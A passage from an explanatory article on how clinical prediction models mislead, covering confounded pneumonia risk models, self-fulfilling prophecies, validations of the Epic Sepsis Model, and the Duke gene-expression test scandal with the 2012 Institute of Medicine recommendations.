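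If the decline is real, it is stronger evidence against relying on doctors to catch AI errors than any of the planted-error experiments. The doctors in those experiments had mostly acquired their skills before AI. The readers who resisted false aneurysm flags did so because they knew what a normal artery looks like, and a doctor trained with AI from the start might never learn that so well.

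## Hospital risk models for pneumonia and sepsis

A hospital can tolerate some over-reliance on a model if it knows how often the model is wrong. Hospitals usually measure this by comparing the model's predictions with patient outcomes in past records. But those outcomes depended partly on how doctors treated the patients, and the records include the doctors' own decisions. A model may predict that a pneumonia patient will survive because doctors have always treated such patients aggressively. It may predict sepsis because a doctor already suspects it. In both cases, the model can be accurate on past records and still mislead a doctor who relies on it.

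### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) recount in *The risks of risk assessment*, the algorithm predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals had often given these patients intensive care, which had lowered their risk of dying.

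The algorithm was statistically correct that patients with asthma had a low risk of death under the care they usually got. The plan wrongly assumed that a patient at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. Sending patients with asthma home because of the prediction would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

A doctor who learned that a model counted asthma as lowering a patient's risk would probably object, but other errors are harder to spot. British GPs use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for statins that people started during those ten years. A patient can therefore appear low-risk because similar people later started statins, and the GP could not tell this from the output.

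### Predictions under intervention

The pneumonia algorithm estimated E[*Y* | *X*], whereas the decision about where to treat a patient needs E[*Y* | *X*, do(treatment)].

*Y* is the outcome, here 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. *X* is the set of patient features the model uses, such as age and asthma. E means the expected value, or average. Because *Y* is always 1 or 0, its average is the share of patients who die, or the probability of death. The vertical bar means "among patients with", so E[*Y* | *X*] is the share of patients with features *X* who die under whatever care their doctors choose. The term do(treatment), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal notation, means that everyone with features *X* gets the stated treatment, regardless of what their doctors would have chosen. An estimate of E[*Y* | *X*, do(treatment)] is a prediction under intervention.

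The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with both pneumonia and asthma, and doctors gave intensive care to nearly all the severe cases.

| Severity | Care | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Intensive | 760 | 38 | 5% |
| Severe | Home | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Mild | Intensive | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Mild | Home | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
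| All | | 1,000 | 53 | 5.3% |

E[*Y* | *X*] is 5.3%. If 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, asthma looks protective.

An analyst might try to correct this by looking only at the 200 patients treated at home. Of these, 14 died, or 7%. That is still much too low, because doctors mostly sent home the mild cases. If the hospital sent everyone home, all 800 severe cases would face the 25% death rate:

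E[*Y* | *X*, do(home)] = 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 20.5%

Deaths would rise from 53 to 205.

This calculation works only if the hospital recorded severity and nothing else influenced both the choice of care and the patient's survival. Statisticians call this condition unconfoundedness. Without a record of severity, the hospital could not find the 20.5% even with data on a million more patients. Even with that record, the estimate is imprecise because the 25% comes from only 40 patients.

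Published models have the same problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model built on data from more than 400,000 people, includes blood pressure medication among its predictors. For one woman on medication, the model predicts a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11%. If a doctor changes the entry to "no medication", the predicted risk falls to 8%. Stopping her tablets would presumably not help her. The more likely explanation for the difference is that people who take the tablets have a history of high blood pressure that the model leaves out.

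Developers often use data from treated patients only, which does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Adding predictors can also make a model misleading. A model of COVID-19 deaths in more than 17 million British adults gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably in part because it included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. French policymakers nearly left smokers out of the measures for shielding vulnerable people.

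The distinction matters less for diagnosis. A surgeon's choice of operation cannot change whether the ovarian tumour that ADNEX assessed was malignant. The distinction also matters less where hardly anyone in the data received a treatment, because the risk under usual care is then close to the risk without that treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that ordinary risk models can help with planning care and preparing patients psychologically, but they object to using them to decide on treatments that change the predicted risk.

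### An accurate model that harms patients

If a hospital had sent its pneumonia patients with asthma home, many would have died in a group the model classified as low-risk. The model's performance would then have looked worse, and someone might have withdrawn it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more worrying possibility, in which a model's AUROC rises even though its use harms patients.

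In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because the side effects are severe. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them and keeps radiotherapy for patients expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

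A hypothetical example can show what happens to the AUROC. Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUROC |
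|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 | 0.71 |

The model gives only two scores, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, since the model predicts that those patients will live. Specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing tumours. Before the change, both were 300 out of 500 (60%), giving an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, sensitivity was 300 out of 400 (75%) and specificity was 400 out of 600 (67%), giving an AUROC of 0.71.

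Because the hospital withdrew radiotherapy, 100 more patients have died within six months. This widened the gap in survival that the model was measuring, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have spared the same number of patients the side effects without causing any extra deaths.

Checking calibration would have revealed a change, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated only if the changes it makes to care don't affect outcomes, so it loses its calibration whether those changes help or harm patients.

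Survival below the prediction suggests harm, although a new strain of flu could also lower survival. The usual response to lost calibration is to update the model on recent data. That would be a bad mistake here, because the updated model would correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would seem to give the hospital an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

A hospital that judges a model by its AUROC could also withdraw one that is helping patients, because preventing the events a model predicts can lower its AUROC. Suppose 500 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and 500 have a 10% risk. A model that correctly identifies the two groups predicts heart attacks with an AUROC of 0.70. If doctors then halve the risk in the high-risk group, they prevent 100 heart attacks, and the AUROC drops to 0.60.

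The cancer example is hypothetical, and the proofs cover a model with one yes-or-no feature in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In practice, an oncologist may well know which tumours respond to radiotherapy. But doctors do use predictions this way. In small cell lung cancer, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling prophecies without assuming that the treatment worked much better in one group than in the other. The danger seems greatest when a poor prediction leads doctors to do less, because the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction.

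### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives every patient a risk score and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

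Epic's documentation and reports by the company with outside researchers gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The results at the alert threshold the hospital had chosen from Epic's recommended range were as follows:

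| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%), but still produced alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis (positive predictive value 12%).

An alert with a low positive predictive value may still be useful, because the doctor only has to look at the patient. A better measure is how often the alert could have given the doctor new information. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged. If each check takes ten minutes, staff would need more than six hours to find one such patient. Some hospitals might accept that for a disease this deadly, but only if staff respond to the 38th alert as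 carefully as the first and the alert comes early enough to help.

One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the gap between 0.63 and the developer's figures does not mean Epic miscalculated. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. If he is right, the developer's AUROC measured how well the model predicted billing codes rather than sepsis itself.

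Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest another possible reason for results like the one in Michigan. If alerts prompt treatment that prevents sepsis, correct warnings look like false alarms, as in the heart attack example. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the gap. For the model to have had a sensitivity of 60% without it, the alerts would have had to prevent about 1,720 cases of sepsis, twice as many as occurred among the flagged patients.

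### Testing the model before doctors act

The Michigan validation included predictions made up to the onset of sepsis. Doctors often suspect sepsis well before a patient meets the formal criteria, and the patient's record includes what they do in response.

Suppose a nurse notices at 10:00 that a patient looks unwell. A doctor orders blood cultures at 10:15 and antibiotics at 10:45. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, so at 11:00 its score rises and sets off an alert. The patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:00. An evaluation that compares the alert with the criteria would count this as three hours' warning, but the alert came 45 minutes after the doctor's first order.

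Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this problem using records of 77,000 adults in hospital at the University of Michigan (Michigan Engineering, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The AUROC was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.63) when they included all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) when they removed every prediction made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports a further test that used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The result was 53%, also close to chance.

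An early warning is supposed to help a doctor who has not yet noticed that a patient is in danger. The first version of the model ranked such patients no better than chance. Its apparent skill came from patients whose doctors were already acting. Automation bias could lead a doctor to take a rising score as independent support for a diagnosis, when the score had risen partly because of the doctor's own orders.

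An AUROC below 0.5 may result from how researchers evaluate the model rather than from the model ranking patients backwards. If they judge each patient by the highest score and cut off predictions at the doctor's first action, patients with sepsis can have fewer chances to score highly. With a score every 15 minutes, a patient without sepsis who stays for a week has 672 chances, while a patient whose doctor suspects sepsis after three hours has 12.

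In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note that cutting off predictions changes both which predictions are included and how common sepsis is among them. They conclude that the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 cannot measure how much of the model's performance came from clinicians' judgment. That seems right, but whatever caused the drop, nobody has shown in these data that the score could give early warning by identifying patients before their doctors did.

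An alert could still be useful after a doctor's first order. Doctors may order a culture and then get busy, and the antibiotics may arrive hours late. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations using different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes. Alerts could do this by reminding doctors to finish what they have started, even if the score ranks patients poorly before that order. If the benefit comes from the reminder, a hospital could ask whether a simple timer on unfinished orders would work as well.

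Other sepsis models could have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models received only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. What staff do for a patient evidently reflects how worried they are, and their worry is often justified.

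Patients also meet formal definitions of sepsis later than clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition. An alert four hours before formal onset would therefore have come three hours after the average time these clinicians would have started antibiotics. Sepsis is easier to recognize in a vignette than in one sick patient among twenty, so the gap between treatment and formal onset is probably shorter in practice.

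### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital trains it further on its own patients. Because it still uses medication, procedures and nursing assessments as inputs, someone had to repeat the timing test to check whether doctors' decisions still influenced its performance.

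In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They first counted all predictions up to the time patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Then they counted only predictions up to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if one came earlier. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

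| Health system | AUROC up to Sepsis-3 | AUROC up to first order | Positive predictive value | Median warning before first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

This is a good reply to the criticism of the first version. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, so the updated model does not rely only on doctors' orders. It also beat the first version, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The first version's performance depended heavily on where it was used, so its Michigan score of 0.63 is not a fixed property of the model.

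At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients still did not have sepsis. If every score above the threshold triggered a separate alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

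Some patients are also missing from the 60% figure. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of cases there.

Doctors could see the alerts during the study, which is a more basic problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ dysfunction and doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can lead a doctor to order the culture and give the antibiotics. If the patient has organ dysfunction for some other reason, such as dehydration, the study then records a false alarm as a case of sepsis. It also counts a patient with sepsis as not having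 it if nobody treats them.

The warning times have the same weakness. When an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture, the alert will come before the order. The records would look similar whether the alert succeeded in making a busy doctor look at a sick patient or only led to a needless culture.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals adopted the new version, and that only the model behind the alerts had changed. This makes a large effect less likely. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version, so the stable rate shows only that the new alerts led to no more diagnoses than the old ones.

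The improvement has also reached only some hospitals. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Which validation would have found each fault

External validation is often treated as the main safeguard for a model, yet it would have found only one of these faults reliably.

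| Fault | Validation that could miss it | Validation that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients look low-risk because of the care they receive | External validation or silent evaluation in hospitals that give the same care | An estimate of the risk under home treatment |
| A model leads doctors to withhold radiotherapy from patients who benefit | AUROC in new patients, before or after adoption | A randomised trial of radiotherapy, analysed by tumour growth; a trial of the model itself |
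| The first Epic model is less accurate than its developer reported | Internal testing | External validation with a clinical definition of sepsis |
| The first Epic model follows doctors' suspicion | External validation that includes predictions made after the first order | The same validation, stopped at the first order |
| Alerts from the second Epic model may create the diagnoses that confirm them | Any validation in which alerts influence the recorded diagnosis | Silent evaluation at a hospital without sepsis alerts |

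Programmers routinely check for data leakage, where a model has access to information from after the time of the prediction. Yang and colleagues explain that the Epic model could pass such a check, because the doctor's order was already in the record when the model used it. But the order would not have been there for a patient whom no one suspected of having sepsis.

Silent evaluation would have kept alerts from influencing the diagnoses, but it would not have solved the asthma problem, because doctors would still have given asthma patients the intensive care that helped them survive. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) argue that even following new patients while doctors use the model isn't enough, because a self-fulfilling prophecy will still look accurate. The most direct remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole groups of clinicians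 and measures patient outcomes.

Such trials are slow and expensive, and data from an earlier trial of the treatment can sometimes replace them. Suppose investigators had already randomised patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours to receive radiotherapy or not. To test the plan of treating only slow-growing tumours, an analyst would select the patients whose random assignment matched it. With the survival rates above and equal numbers of each tumour, 60% of the treated slow-growing group and 20% of the untreated fast-growing group would have survived, an average of 40%. The average would have been 50% if all patients had received radiotherapy. The hospital could have rejected its plan without withdrawing treatment from anyone. Unlike a cluster trial, this method assumes that doctors would follow the plan exactly.

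The simplest useful step for the Epic model would have been to run it silently before the first alert went live and record when doctors first acted. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but by the time they studied the second version, the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could still run the new version silently while the old one kept sending alerts, though the old alerts would keep influencing the diagnoses.

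Waiting could also harm patients. In four months, Michigan recorded 1,345 cases of sepsis that the second version could have flagged. At the study's threshold, it flagged about 800 of them, along with about 5,300 patients without sepsis. Withholding the alerts for those four months would have spared staff the 5,300 false alarms, but if the alerts save lives, it would also have delayed treatment for some of the 800 patients. The study did not measure the alerts' effect on deaths, so it can't show whether waiting would have done more harm than good.

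## The Duke gene-expression tests that chose patients' chemotherapy

Between 2007 and 2010, doctors at Duke University in North Carolina used computer predictions to choose chemotherapy for patients in three cancer trials. Unlike the researchers who validated Epic's sepsis models, the outside statisticians who checked Duke's predictions could not rely on the data being correct or be sure which model they were testing. They could not reproduce the predictions, journals retracted the papers behind them, and a federal office found that one of the Duke researchers had altered data.

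### From cell lines to a choice of drug

About 70% of patients with ovarian cancer respond to standard first treatment. A test that identified the other 30% beforehand could spare them a drug that would not help. In October 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had built such tests for seven common chemotherapy drugs.

They started from the NCI-60, a panel of human tumour cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing. Data on how these lines respond to every chemotherapy drug in use are public. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

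1. A laboratory exposes each cell line to a range of doses and estimates the dose that cuts growth by 50%. Sensitive lines need little of the drug and resistant lines need a lot.
2. The developers pick lines from the two extremes. For the drug temozolomide, they reported using six sensitive and nine resistant lines.
3. They compare gene expression, meaning how active each gene is, between the two groups, using microarrays (chips that measure thousands of genes at once). The genes that differ most become the signature. The one for temozolomide had 45 genes.
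4. They fit a model that converts the activity of those genes into a probability that a sample is sensitive.
5. A hospital runs a microarray on a patient's tumour, and the model estimates the probability that the drug will work.

Because of the third step, even a worthless signature can easily separate the chosen cell lines. The doxorubicin analysis began with 12,558 gene measurements. If none of them were related to the drug, about 126 would still differ between the two groups by chance at the 1% significance level. Researchers therefore have to test a signature on samples they didn't use to build it.

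Potti and colleagues reported that theirs had done so in breast, ovarian and leukaemia samples, among others. *Discover* magazine named the work one of the top six genetics stories of 2006, and 212 papers had cited it by August 2009.

### The three trials

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) requested after the case, gives the number of patients in each trial.

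| Trial | Drugs to choose between | Planned patients | Enrolled by July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin or pemetrexed | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | Vinorelbine or pemetrexed, with cisplatin | 117 | 24 |
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin or docetaxel | 270 | 56 |

Even taken at face value, Duke's evidence for some of these tests was thin. The researchers had checked the cisplatin test on ovarian cancer cell lines and tumours, but never on a lung tumour. They had checked the pemetrexed test only on 17 lung cancer cell lines, and had not tested whether it worked in patients. In a grant application in March 2008, Potti wrote that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients. The early lung cancer trial, registered five months before, used it for that purpose. The vinorelbine test does not appear to have been published.

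### Shifted names, reversed labels and reused samples

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes were statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where colleagues wanted to use the Duke tests. The published methods were too vague to follow, so the two used the posted data and figures to reconstruct what the Duke group must have done.

Baggerly and Coombes first found gene lists that were off by one row. The genes that Duke listed for cisplatin did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines, but the genes one row further down did. After this correction, Duke's own software reproduced 41 of the 45 entries. The other four included ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA repair genes that the Duke paper had cited as biological evidence for the test. Two of the four were not on the microarray that supplied the data.

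Potti and Nevins replied that such errors were clerical and had no effect on the tests. This is plausible for the shifted names, because the software could have used the right genes while someone copied out the wrong ones. But it does not explain the four extra genes. And a doctor who found the test more credible because of ERCC1 was misled even if the errors had no effect on the tests.

The reversed labels were more dangerous. The lists of sensitive and resistant cell lines were swapped at least once for every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check more than once. In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have tumours with high activity of gene G, and the other 50 have tumours with low activity. Drug A works in 70% of the high-activity group and 30% of the low-activity group, while drug B works in 50% of both. If someone swaps the labels on the cell lines, the model predicts that tumours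 with high activity will resist drug A.

| How doctors choose the drug | High-G patients who respond | Low-G patients who respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with correct labels | 35 of 50, on A | 25 of 50, on B | 60 |
| Test with reversed labels | 25 of 50, on B | 15 of 50, on A | 40 |
| No test, everyone gets B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 |

With reversed labels, ten fewer patients respond than if nobody had used a test. Validation on correctly labelled patients would expose the mistake, because the test's AUROC for response to drug A would be 0.30 instead of 0.70. But if the validation labels are also reversed, the two errors cancel out in the AUROC, which is 0.70 again even though using the test would still put patients on the wrong drug.

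Baggerly and Coombes suspected something like this with doxorubicin. Duke's researchers had tested their doxorubicin signature on leukaemia samples from 122 patients and described 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The study that supplied the samples had described 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant to a closely related drug.

The test samples were not independent either. Only 84 of the 122 were distinct, and some appeared up to four times. One sample was labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. Duke posted a corrected list of 95 samples in 2008, but only 80 were distinct, and six of those were labeled both sensitive and resistant. At least 29 more were labeled resistant when the original study would have called them sensitive.

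The researchers may also have kept only the samples that fitted the model best. *Findings of the Office of Research Misconduct* (2015), on the statistics blog Error Statistics, quotes a whistleblower's allegation that they did. Selecting samples this way can make any test look good. If a useless test is right on 20 of 40 samples, discarding 15 of its 20 mistakes raises its apparent accuracy from 50% to 80%.

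A European breast cancer study, which Potti and Nevins co-authored, appeared to provide outside validation. Its best result was an AUROC of 0.943 for the drug cyclophosphamide. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they tried to recompute it. They also pointed out that cyclophosphamide does nothing to cells in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form first. Cell lines therefore could not have shown the sensitivity or resistance to it that the method required.

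When they applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance, so they doubted that any correction could make the tests work.

### Suspension, restart and retraction

*Nature Medicine* published a letter from the MD Anderson group in November 2007, alongside a rebuttal from Duke, and rejected a second letter in 2008. Two other journals also rejected letters about related papers.

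Bradford Perez, a medical student working in Potti's laboratory, had also noticed problems. In a memo written in spring 2008 and published as *The Med Student's Memo* (2015), he complained that nobody had made a sincere effort to address his concerns and that his superiors had called them a "difference of opinion". According to The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (2015), Nevins and several deans pressed him not to make a final complaint. The Institute of Medicine had been told that no such warning reached Duke's leaders, but emails published by The Cancer Letter contradict this.

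Baggerly and Coombes published their full reanalysis in September 2009. NCI was already worried because it had just reviewed a proposal for another trial based on six of the tests. It contacted Duke, which suspended the three trials in October and asked two outside statisticians to review the work.

The reviewers said they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results. They still concluded that the approach was likely to succeed, and Duke restarted the trials early in 2010. The reviewers also believed, wrongly, that no trial was using the pemetrexed test. During the review, Baggerly had sent Duke a report that the validation samples for the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests were mislabelled. Nevins asked Duke's leaders to withhold the report from the reviewers, and the leaders did so because they thought it might bias the review.

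NCI then discovered that it was partly funding the cisplatin trial and demanded the data. Its staff could not reproduce the results. In July 2010, The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had misstated his credentials. That month, 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to NCI's director, and Duke suspended the trials again. William Barry, a Duke statistician, later found the original laboratory measurements for the cisplatin test. The test had predicted the values in the file that NCI received, but its predictions had no association with the original measurements.

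Duke ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011, and the first retraction came in the same period. Duke eventually asked 162 co-authors about 40 of Potti's papers and expected to retract about two-thirds of the papers, in whole or in part. According to The BMJ, patients who sued in 2011 alleged that the trials had exposed them to unnecessary and harmful chemotherapy. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) mentions multiple settled lawsuits.

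No one knows how many patients did worse because of the tests. If the predictions were pure noise, patients got a standard drug more or less at random. If the predictions were sound except that they were reversed, patients did worse than they would have with a randomly chosen drug.

### Altered data and misplaced trust

The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, concluded in *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in data for the doxorubicin test. He had also switched the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples for a lung cancer test and changed values in the cisplatin file sent to NCI. In a grant application, he had claimed that six of 33 patients responded to another drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the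 findings. He agreed to five years of supervision if he returned to research with federal health funding.

The notice does not mention the shifted gene names or the swapped cell-line labels. Baggerly and Coombes treated these as simple mistakes like those they had often seen in other laboratories. Such mistakes are easy to make when a spreadsheet labels groups 0 and 1. A second analyst could have caught them by rerunning the code with every gene and cell line labelled by name.

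Rerunning the code would not have exposed the altered patient data. Checking the totals would not have exposed it either, because 12 of the 24 reversed responses went in each direction and the file still showed 34 responders and 99 non-responders. Someone had to compare the file with the hospital's records line by line to catch the changes, and preventing them required someone other than the developers to hold the outcomes until the predictions were final. Nevins defended the tests in 2009 by citing the European study as a blinded validation, but some of its co-authors said it had never been blinded.

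Most of the people who let the tests reach patients did not falsify anything. The journals missed warning signs that a statistician should have seen. The 2006 paper, for instance, attributed results from simple linear regression to a log-rank test, a method for survival times. Duke's protocol committee apparently took publication in good journals as proof of sound science. It could have required one successful test on tumours of the type the trial would treat. The cisplatin trial would not have met that requirement.

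Duke's ethics board reasoned that the tests posed no significant risk because they only chose among standard drugs. That is true of a useless test, which in the invented example leaves 50 patients responding, the same as no test, but a reversed test would steer patients toward the drug less likely to help them. In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the investigators that they needed its permission to use the tests experimentally. The Institute of Medicine thinks an earlier FDA review would probably have uncovered some of the problems, since the agency would have asked for validation data and a model that was no longer being changed.

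Some investigators had financial reasons to favor the tests. They held patents on them or had ties to companies set up to sell them, and did not disclose these interests. A member of the board that monitored the trials had worked closely with some of the lead investigators. The Cancer Letter reported that Duke also let Nevins decide which criticisms the outside reviewers saw. An independent body in charge of the review could have heard from Baggerly directly. The federal settlement covers only Potti, and The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) criticized it for not addressing Duke's responsibility.

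### The 2012 recommendations

"Omics" is the large-scale study of biological molecules, including gene expression. The Institute of Medicine recommended that an omics test go through these steps before anyone uses it to direct patients' care.

1. **Release the data and code.** Developers put the data in an independently managed database, with a description of how they produced it, and make the code and the full computational procedure available. Commercial developers may instead submit the code and procedure to the FDA or describe them in a publication.
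2. **Specify the test fully and lock it.** They write down the molecular measurements, every computational step, the cut-offs and the intended use, and then stop changing them. Duke had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours. It had also used three different rules to combine predictions for several drugs, so nobody could say which rule the studies had validated.
3. **Confirm it on independent samples.** These must suit the intended use and have played no part in building the model. Where feasible, the developers should not see the outcomes until they have locked the test and applied it.
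4. **Validate it in an accredited laboratory.** A laboratory certified under the federal rules for clinical testing checks that the test measures what it should reliably, and that its result matches the patient's condition or response.
5. **Consult the FDA.** Developers discuss the test and its intended use with the agency before step 4 begins, and talk to it again before a trial. The report describes this second consultation as a legal requirement if the result will influence treatment.

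A trial can then measure clinical utility, ideally by randomising patients. If the developers change the test during the trial, they must amend the protocol and consult the FDA, and a substantial change may mean starting again.

The report also recommends that universities name an official to handle serious scientific criticism, that journals set up procedures for reported errors and require reporting checklists, and that funders support independent confirmation. Funders had generally declined to pay for confirmation because it was not original research. NCI statistician Lisa McShane, who had tried to reproduce the cisplatin results, later led the development of criteria for the same kind of test, published as *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* (McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues, 2013).

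### Do the rules suit honest models?

Although the rules came out of a scandal, most of them address ordinary error and so are relevant to developers who have falsified nothing. The committee finished three years before the misconduct finding, and it also studied six tests already on sale, including Oncotype DX. It examined OvaCheck too, which never reached clinical use and whose discovery work contained methodological errors. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida also moved too fast, enrolling four patients in a trial guided by tests related to Duke's while a separate study was still trying to validate them.

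Releasing data and code probably helps more against honest mistakes than against fraud. Other people can find an honest mistake in the released files, but a dishonest developer can release an altered file, as happened with the cisplatin data. Confirming the predictions on samples whose outcomes the developer cannot see works against both mistakes and fraud.

The requirement to lock a test is harder to apply to some current models. A gene signature used to choose chemotherapy can stay fixed throughout a trial, but each hospital has its own version of Epic's second sepsis model, which may need updating when patients or laboratory methods change. Under the 2012 rules, a changed test must be validated again. If that takes a year, a hospital could spend the year using a model it knows is out of date. A reasonable compromise is to lock each version, record the changes and check the new version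 on stored cases before it replaces the old one. Without a lock, a hospital cannot know whether its validation applies to the model it is using, as with GPT-4, whose advice on chest pain changed between 2023 and 2024.

Recent evidence on compliance is indirect. The search by Abulibdeh and colleagues suggests that developers of AI devices often skip outcome studies, but the researchers did not audit gene-expression tests or count how many developers lock a model before a trial. Baggerly and Coombes cite a 2009 review that gives reason not to assume that researchers follow the rules. Of the 18 papers it examined in *Nature Genetics*, which already required authors to deposit their raw data, ten were impossible to reproduce even in principle.

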